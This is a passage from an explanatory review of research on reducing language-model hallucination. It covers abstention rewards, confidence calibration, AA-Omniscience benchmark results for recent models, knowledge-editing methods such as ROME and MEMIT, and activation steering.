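The training algorithm samples several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose three responses are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know". Under the second reward, the average is −0.75, so training reinforces the abstention. If the other three are right, the average is 0.75 and training discourages the abstention. Under the first reward, the abstention and the wrong answers all score −1, so training can't favour one over the other, and the models almost stopped abstaining.

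Wei and colleagues trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the average results when the models answered from their weights. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Attempts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
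| Llama, abstention loses 1 point | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Llama, abstention scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen, abstention loses 1 point | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen, abstention scores 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

The share of attempted answers that were right rose from 37% to 60% for Llama and from 29% to 59% for Qwen. It would have stayed the same if the models had abstained more often without regard to what they knew. The copies that almost always answered show roughly how many correct answers each model could have given. Compared with those copies, Llama made 68% fewer errors but gave 16% fewer correct answers, and Qwen made 82% fewer errors but gave 35% fewer correct answers.

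About 40% of the remaining attempts were wrong, but the reward favored answering whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining, in a test where Llama answered CRAG questions using retrieved documents.

| Score for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
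| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 cut errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again cut errors by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1. The model could easily recognise some of its errors, but the rest were hard to separate from its correct answers, as Yona and colleagues' conjecture predicts.

The experiment also supports the earlier argument against fixed demonstrations. For comparison, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and fine-tuned a copy of the model to say "I don't know" when none was right. Qwen then answered 11.3% of questions wrongly, about the same as with the better reward, but only 9.8% correctly, about half as many as with that reward. Adding the same labels to training with the better reward didn't help. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge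 changes during training.

### Training a model to state its confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model answer every question and state its confidence as a number. As in the reward described earlier, the model received a point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. They prove that other proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score if the penalty is bounded.

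A logarithmic penalty is proper but unbounded, and it can reward deliberate mistakes. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence, earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence. They tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In the table, "gap" is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

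| Reward | HotpotQA: correct | Gap | AUROC | Other sets: correct | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right or wrong, minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model answered every question, so its gains didn't come from abstaining. Its accuracy stayed about the same as under the ordinary reward, but its confidence matched that accuracy far more closely. The higher AUROC shows that its confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which could not have resulted from lowering confidence equally on every answer.

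The copy trained on right-or-wrong rewards already had some of that ability. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the confidence the other copy learned to state. The new reward may therefore have taught the model to put an existing signal into words on this task. On the six other datasets, the stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60 for the token probability.

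It also did better there than a second full-sized model trained to judge the first copy's answers, which reached 0.58 to 0.60. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own answer can reuse the representations that produced it. That would support the incentive argument, but they also offer two other explanations and don't determine which is right. An AUROC of 0.68 is still too low to remove most errors without withholding many correct answers.

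In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Kalai and colleagues' proposal directly. They trained a small, 4-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems. For each problem, they chose a random confidence threshold, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty for errors to match.

This version failed because the model became more cautious overall but barely adjusted to the stated threshold. It refused too often even when errors carried no penalty, and remained overconfident at the strictest threshold. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds introduce into training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed, since an error loses 99 points at a threshold of 0.99.

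They had more success when the model stated a confidence and a separate rule compared it with the threshold afterwards. Averaging the reward over evenly spread thresholds gives the same formula that Damani and colleagues used. On a set of hard competition problems, abstaining in this way raised the ratio of correct to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, by a factor of about 2.2, against about 1.2 for GPT-5. (These factors assume that the published logarithms are natural ones.)

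Both versions reward the same policy in principle, so the first failed because of the training rather than the incentive. That failure still matters for Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because leading models also adjusted too little when told the penalty. The experiment was preliminary, though, with one small model and only 60 training steps.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to individual steps of a solution, using only the final answer's correctness as the reward. The model learned to flag doubtful steps, but the ratio of correct to wrong improved by a factor of only about 1.2. This is a start on handling long responses that mix true and false claims. A biography would be harder, because its claims don't all lead to one answer that a grader can check.

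### Whether the caution carries over

A model that has learned honest caution should stay cautious on unfamiliar kinds of question but still answer those it can. Wei and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems, which were not in the training data. Before the training, Llama got 83.0% right. The copy fine-tuned on fixed "I don't know" labels had learned a habit of refusing. It abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right. The copy trained with the better reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, so it had learned something closer to judging whether it could answer.

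That judgment was less reliable on harder factual questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, the reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 64.7% to 16.0% when the model had no documents to consult. But Llama answered only 8.2% of the questions correctly, so about two thirds of its attempts were wrong, even though the reward had taught it to answer only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

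The model Damani and colleagues trained shows the same partial transfer. Its confidence gap was 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.21 on other kinds. They note that it could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Wu and colleagues report that their mathematics-trained model was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that gets few questions right can be well calibrated by always stating low confidence.

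### What a hallucination rate measures

The most useful public test of hallucination in leading models is AA-Omniscience, from the company Artificial Analysis. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its net score gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

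The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which has an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that were not correct.

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions and partial answers. It therefore differs from how often a user will see a false answer. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

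In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that model answered 50% of questions correctly and 15% of the rest wrongly (its hallucination rate), so it was wrong on 7.5% of all questions. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and had a 51% hallucination rate, so it was wrong on about 19% of all questions. Their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43, because Astra's extra correct answers made up for its extra errors.

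The rate can mislead. A model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left on which to abstain, which can raise its rate. If two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, but the first answers 50% correctly and the second 80%, their rates are 20% and 50%. A model can also have a low rate while answering few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the current version of the benchmark, at 8%.

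### The price of Gemini's caution

Google's models are the best available test of whether a low error rate requires a large loss of utility, because successive versions had similar accuracy but very different error rates. Artificial Analysis lists 56% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a net score of 33 in June 2026, which at 55% accuracy means it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. Its score was seven points below the 40 that Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5. The table covers the original version of the benchmark, and the last column ignores partial answers.

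| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | about 49% | about 22% | about 29% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% | 23% |

From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro Preview, wrong answers fell by about 17 points and correct answers by one. From 3.1 Pro Preview to Argon, wrong answers fell by about another 14 points and correct answers by five, so Argon gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers and 9% fewer correct ones than 3.1 Pro Preview. The figures for 3.1 Pro Preview could be off by a few points, since Fable 5's net score moved from 40 in June to about 43 in September.

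The 9% may understate how many correct answers Argon withheld, because Argon is newer than its predecessor and may know more. Claude Fable 5.1 provides a basis for a rough upper estimate. At the start of September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 67.2% accuracy, the highest measured up to then. If Argon would have matched that by answering every question, it withheld about a quarter of its correct answers (17 of every 67) and avoided more than three quarters of its errors.

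In Yona and colleagues' simulation, cutting errors by a similar amount also removed about 28% of correct answers, even at an AUROC of 0.85. Even on this unfavourable assumption, then, Argon separates its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as the best methods in their review. The comparison is rough because the simulation started with fewer errors.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions can't be compared. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools. Scores on the public and private questions agree closely across 86 models, so leading models probably haven't just memorised the public ones.

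Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) implies 48% accuracy for Argon on this version, with a hallucination rate of 4%. Argon therefore answered about 2% of questions wrongly, and only about 4% of the answers it gave were wrong. It stayed below the 5% target while still answering nearly half of the questions correctly, whereas the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 would have had to withhold about 97% of its correct answers to meet that target.

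This is strong evidence that reducing hallucination on short factual questions doesn't have to make a model much less useful. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that some errors can't be separated from correct answers. Argon still gave some wrong answers, and it may have withheld many correct ones to keep the number of wrong ones so low.

### Knowing more, or abstaining more

A developer can also reduce errors by teaching a model more facts. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the part of the company's FACTS benchmark that tests knowledge held in the weights. Yet on AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro still guessed in most cases where it lacked the answer. It had learned more facts without becoming much more likely to abstain, which fits Yona and colleagues' account of past progress.

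Claude Fable 5.2 has taken this approach furthest. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% of questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because it usually guesses when it doesn't know. (The tested system can pass safety-flagged questions to another model, so the score isn't entirely Fable's.)

Whether Fable or a Gemini model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The next table applies the threshold rule's penalties to the models' ordinary answers on version 1.1. Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated from its net score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50%.

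| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

With a 1-point penalty for each error, Fable is well ahead. At 3 points, Fable and the two Gemini models are effectively tied, given the rounding in the published figures. At 9 points, where answering is worthwhile only if a model is at least 90% sure, Argon leads and Fable would score higher by never answering. The models weren't told about these penalties and might abstain more if they were.

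Carbon's results also show that knowledge and caution can improve together. The share of questions it answered correctly was 10 percentage points higher than Argon's, while the share it answered wrongly was only about 2.5 points higher.

Not all developers have made their models more cautious. Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 on the original version, but it also guessed more often, and in its net score the added errors cancelled the gain in accuracy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate to 50%. These changes are consistent with the claim that developers still have reasons to favour guessing.

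That incentive may be weakening. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its main index of model intelligence, where accuracy counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for 5%. This gives developers who want a high ranking some reason to train their models to abstain.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Gemini's results show that a leading model can hallucinate much less and remain useful, but they don't show that training on its answers alone caused the drop. Artificial Analysis' reports on Argon and Carbon describe their scores, prices and features without explaining how Google trained them. Gemini 3 Pro's training methods were also undisclosed.

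Google could have penalised wrong answers, in line with the incentive argument. It could also have chosen different training data, had the model check its answers before replying, or used a probe's reading as part of the reward. The benchmark scores would look much the same in each case. The first explanation is plausible because researchers in the small-model experiments greatly reduced hallucination by improving only the reward.

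### What longer reasoning does

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning effort a model uses. Calderon and colleagues found that this reasoning helps models recall facts. It could also help them detect when they are guessing. But Damani and colleagues cite one study in which reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned for longer, and another in which training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining.

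Current models show both patterns. Carbon's hallucination rate on version 1.1 rises from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort. Fable 5.2 improves slightly between "high" and "max" effort. Its accuracy rises from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, so the share of questions it answers wrongly falls from about 13% to 12%.

Rewarding a model for judging its answers honestly seems to matter more than having it write about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told their calibrated model to skip its written analysis of its own uncertainty, its confidence gap on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the copy rewarded only for correct answers to write such an analysis, its gap fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model can apparently learn to judge its answers without writing about them at length.

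### Longer answers with sources

Short questions with one correct answer are the easiest to train and test on. Models do much worse when they have to write long answers and support them. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model, playing the user, read each reply and asked follow-up questions. Except on programming questions, the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim.

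A judging program split the replies into single claims, searched for the cited sources and read their full text where it could. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source was wrong, missing or didn't support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described its questions as time-sensitive, although their answers must not change over time. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions.

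Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, about 30% with web search and about 60% without it. GPT-5.2 with thinking and search also had a rate of about 30%. Models of similar age do far better on easier tests. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with search answers 95% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and that GPT-5 models make errors in only about 1% of claims on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects.

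The HalluHard figures are percentages of claims rather than questions. They overstate how often the models make false statements, because they also count true statements attributed to the wrong source. The models are also about a year old, and later ones may do better. Even so, the models' answers still contained many unsupported details when they used search, and a model could misreport a document even after finding the right one.

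Errors also became more common later in a conversation, because models built on their earlier mistakes. The small-model experiments didn't train for this, since they rewarded a single answer to each question and the models never had to check an earlier answer.

Developers could extend output training to such conversations by using a judging program to reward each supported claim, but the reward would be only as accurate as the program. Fan and colleagues' program agreed with human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a reference was right, but only 88% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim.

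## What knowledge editing shows

Unlike output training, knowledge editing lets a developer choose which weights to change. If a false belief is stored in an identifiable place, the developer could correct it there. This would be most useful for consistent errors like the misprinted birth year, which probes and abstention tend to miss.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL, a long-obsolete model with 1.5 billion weights, but many later methods build on ROME or use it as a baseline.

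### Finding where a model recalls a fact

ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". To find out which activations matter for recalling it, the researchers run the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
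3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded activation, at one token and one layer, and let the computation continue.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried information about the fact. This procedure is called causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one activation then raised the probability to 30.1%, that activation's effect would be 30 percentage points.

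Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

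### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

They then treated one weight matrix in such an MLP, *W*, as a key-value store. The key *k* is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the value *Wk* represents what the model recalls about it. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key, *k*\*. The researchers put the name after various short random texts and average the activations that enter *W*.
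2. Find the new value, *v*\*. They search for an MLP output that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower.
3. Change the weights so that *k*\* produces *v*\*.

The new matrix is

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

*C* summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, which mathematicians call rank-one. Multiplying out the formula gives the edited output for any key *k*:

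*Ŵk* = *Wk* + *s*(*v*\* − *Wk*\*), where *s* = (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

The number *s* measures how much a key overlaps with the Space Needle's. For the Space Needle, *s* is 1 and the output is *v*\*, while for a key with no overlap, *s* is 0 and the output doesn't change. If another Seattle landmark has an *s* of 0.1, its output shifts a tenth as much as the Space Needle's. One such shift may do no harm, but the shifts from a thousand edits can accumulate.

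To test ROME, the researchers replaced 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL with false ones, one at a time. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4%. The edits also affected free text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician".

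This is strong evidence that MLP weights help cause a model's factual answers. But editing could insert false statements into the weights as easily as it would true ones. So the experiment located associations between subjects and objects, not a signal that marks some of them as true.

### Many facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of *K*₁ are the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of *R* are the gaps between the desired and current outputs, MEMIT adds

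Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to the weights. *C*₀ represents the associations already in the layer, and a larger *C*₀ protects them more. ROME forces its one new fact to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT looks for the smallest total error over old and new facts together. It also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it uses layers 3 to 8. The first makes a sixth of the change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on.

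Inserting 10,000 true facts into GPT-J with the editing method MEMIT raised the model's accuracy on them from 26.4% to 96.7% and hardly changed its accuracy on unrelated facts. With 10,000 false facts, MEMIT scored 85.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines whether the edits succeeded, whether they held when the prompt was rephrased, and whether they left other facts unchanged. ROME, which made the 10,000 edits one at a time, scored 50.3. With both methods, an edit doesn't carry over to the reversed statement, so a developer who inserts "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" must separately insert "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

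### Edits that work where the fact is not

Causal tracing guided the choice of layers for both methods, so edits seemed to work because they changed the place where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. They compared how strongly tracing linked each fact to a layer with how well ROME could overwrite the fact by editing that layer.

Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained another 0.1%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits in those usual layers still worked. The result held for other editing methods and for a second dataset. Even when the researchers redesigned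 the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing may still correctly show where information flows, but a successful edit doesn't confirm that it does. This helps developers in one way, because they can change an answer without first finding where the old one came from. It also weakens the idea that a false belief is stored in one place.

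### Consequences that fail to follow

A person who learns that Lionel Messi moved to Inter Miami will also revise which league he plays in and probably which country he lives in. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models do the same. It counted only successful edits, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. Some questions asked about logical consequences. For example, if an edit gave someone a new sibling, a question could ask who that sibling's siblings are. Other questions asked about facts that should have stayed the same.

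Average accuracy for the weight-editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%. Edits carried over well to a subject's other names but often not to logical consequences, especially for popular subjects. For ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on those consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. About a third of ROME's failures on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA were new wrong answers or irrelevant text, so correcting one falsehood can create others.

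A much simpler method did better. It left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On edits to random facts in LLaMA, its average accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 48.7% for ROME. The model could evidently reason much better from a new fact in its prompt than from one edited into its weights.

### Editing real hallucinations

Most early tests of knowledge editing inserted invented facts or used questions that the model could often answer already. For example, Llama 2 7B got between 37% and 61% right on three popular editing datasets before any editing. Huang, Chen and colleagues therefore built HalluEditBench from errors that models had actually made (*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, 2024). They checked the answers of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights against the database Wikidata and kept about 2,000 errors for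 each model.

The paper's example is a model that names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist when the answer should be Jakub Pachocki. The table lists the five measures and the main results for seven editing methods. FT-M fine-tunes one chosen layer on the correct answer.

| Measure | What it tests | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The question the model got wrong | Who is OpenAI's chief scientist? | FT-M corrected about 60% of errors in two models, against nearly 100% on older tests |
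| Generalisation | The same fact in other forms | Is Pachocki the chief scientist? | Most methods improved it slightly or made it worse |
| Portability | Reasoning from the fact, in up to six steps | Where was the chief scientist born? | Most methods did worse than no editing |
| Locality | Other facts about the subject stay the same | Who is OpenAI's CEO? | Under 40% of answers stayed the same in two models, except with FT-M and prompting |
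| Robustness | Keeping the correction when a user objects | "Your answer is wrong" | Fell sharply in Llama 2; ROME and MEMIT held up in the other two models |

The two methods that corrected the most errors left the original weights unchanged. One put the correct fact in the prompt. The other, GRACE, stores corrections in a separate memory and applies one when a question matches it. GRACE often failed when the question was reworded, and with either method, models easily dropped the correction when a user objected.

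Before editing, the models correctly answered some rephrased versions of questions they had gotten wrong. Those errors look more like failures of recall than false beliefs that editing could correct.

### Scores under realistic testing

Editing methods also looked better than they were because of how researchers scored them. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identified four practices that raised scores. Testers asked the question exactly as they had during the edit, and gave partial credit for answers that shared some tokens with the right one. They also fed the model the correct earlier tokens as it wrote, so that one mistake could not lead to another. Finally, they cut off the answer at the length of the correct one, which can hide an error, as when an edited model gave the target answer "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

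In the realistic test, the model read ordinary instructions, wrote its answer unaided and decided when to stop, and a second model judged the whole answer. On questions that Llama 2 7B had got wrong, editing succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The next table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column covers 1,000 edits made in a row, using questions that all three of the models tested had originally got wrong. WISE is another method that adds a separate memory.

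| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

A single ROME or MEMIT edit still corrected its target error about two thirds of the time. After a long sequence of edits, the average score for leaving unrelated answers intact fell to about 21% across the three models. FT-M retained the most corrections, but in Llama 3 it preserved almost none of the unrelated answers.

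The damage builds up gradually. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 100 facts in five batches, each new batch disrupted the earlier ones, and later edits worked less well. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports the same pattern in GPT-J, where neighbouring facts deteriorated steadily as the edits continued. The overlap in ROME's formula would lead one to expect this. MEMIT does better when it makes all its edits together, as in its original test. Even so, no combination of method and batch size that Yang and colleagues tried on Llama 3 reached 30% for 1,000 facts.

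Editors developed in 2026 are better but still have this limit. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents RoSE, which beat three rival methods over short sequences of edits. On Llama 3.1 8B, its overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. Huang and colleagues used one database to find more than 12,000 errors in Llama 2, so 40 edits would make little difference to a model's overall hallucination rate.

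In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) present LightEdit, which looks up relevant corrections, adds them to the question and lowers the probability of the model's original answer, without rewriting the stored fact. It outperformed other methods for long sequences of edits on three benchmarks, which again suggests that supplying a fact works better than writing it into the weights. Better engineering may still prevent models from collapsing under repeated edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), for example, studies a normalisation technique for long sequences.

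### What a consistent change of belief would be

Better engineering wouldn't settle what an edited model ought to believe. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that philosophers have argued for decades over how a rational person should revise their beliefs. Suppose an editor tells a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and the new fact doesn't determine which. Realistic updates can raise the same difficulty. If the model learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it must stop giving that address, but the update doesn't supply a new one.

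The right conclusion also depends on what else the model believes and how reliable the source is, but an editor usually supplies only a prompt and an answer. A model may not even have one set of beliefs to revise, since it may express the beliefs of different speakers in different contexts.

To get a definite standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues generated noisy sentences from Wikidata facts and trained a small language model on them from scratch. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities an ideal reasoner with the same data would assign to related facts after each edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from these.

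Researchers who develop editing methods can reply that they promise only targeted repair. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and said they didn't intend it for large-scale use. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) defines success as precise updates that preserve the model's core capabilities, and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes the task similarly. This defence is reasonable for a wrong birth year, which affects little besides the person's age. It is much weaker for a fact about someone's mother or employer, because a model that changes one answer and keeps the related ones will contradict itself. The defence also drops part of the original goal, which according to Hase and colleagues included logical consistency in earlier papers on editing.

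### Who supplies the truth

All these methods need someone who already knows which of the model's answers are wrong and what the right answers are. A developer who knows this could instead reward the model for giving the right answers, or store them where the model can look them up. Cohen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found that placing the correct fact in the prompt usually worked better than changing the weights. A successful edit therefore shows that a developer can correct an answer by working on a model's internals, but not that they have to.

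Editing makes most sense for a short list of important errors that a model keeps repeating. An edit can replace such an error with the right answer, whereas abstention would only hide it. But an edit doesn't help the model recognise which other facts it lacks. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will keep guessing plausible facts for which it has no evidence. For example, a developer could write Adam Kalai's birthday into DeepSeek-V3, and the model might still invent a birthday for someone else absent from its training data.

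## Do internal readings lower hallucination more than training on answers does?

Knowledge editing corrects errors that a developer has already found. A developer can also use a model's activations to address errors no one has found yet, by steering the model or flagging doubtful claims while it writes, or by using a probe's scores as a training reward. If eliminating hallucination requires reading the model's internal representations, these methods should do better than training on answers alone. Few experiments test this directly, and their results are mixed.

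### Steering towards true answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced a method that later steering work often uses as a baseline. Researchers start with questions whose answers are labelled true or false. They look for attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention component) whose activations separate true answers from false ones, and find the direction that points towards the true ones. While the model writes, they shift those heads' activations in that direction.

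*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on changing a model's answers without retraining it. In one experiment with LLaMA 7B, this kind of steering raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 30.5% to 42.3%. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. The average penalty per token rose from 2.16 to 2.41, so the typical probability the model gave the actual next token fell from about 11.5% to 9%.

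A steered model can also become more truthful by answering fewer questions. According to *IDEEA* (2026), the 2023 method raised the share of true answers from Llama 2 7B, but the model refused to answer 31% of the time, so its combined score fell sharply. *IDEEA* avoids this by grouping the activations into clusters, each with its own direction, and using the direction closest to the model's activations for each input. This worked better, which fits Orgad and colleagues' conclusion that models have several signals of truthfulness.

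Steering seems much less able to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion weights. They fitted probes to separate right from wrong answers to 500 trivia questions, then pushed the activations along the separating direction just before the model began its answer. They tried six strengths on each model, and none of the 42 combinations corrected a single error. The test was narrow, since they changed only one layer at one position and six of the models had no post-training, but no form of steering can recover a fact that the model never stored.

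All these figures compare a steered model with the same model unsteered, so they don't show whether rewarding the model for honest abstention would have worked better.

### Flagging invented details as a model writes

Most of the probes described so far judge short answers or single statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that mark invented names, dates and citations inside long answers while the model is still writing. They made the training data in three steps:

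1. They asked models for detailed answers about people, court cases, research topics and other subjects.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each specific detail and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations.
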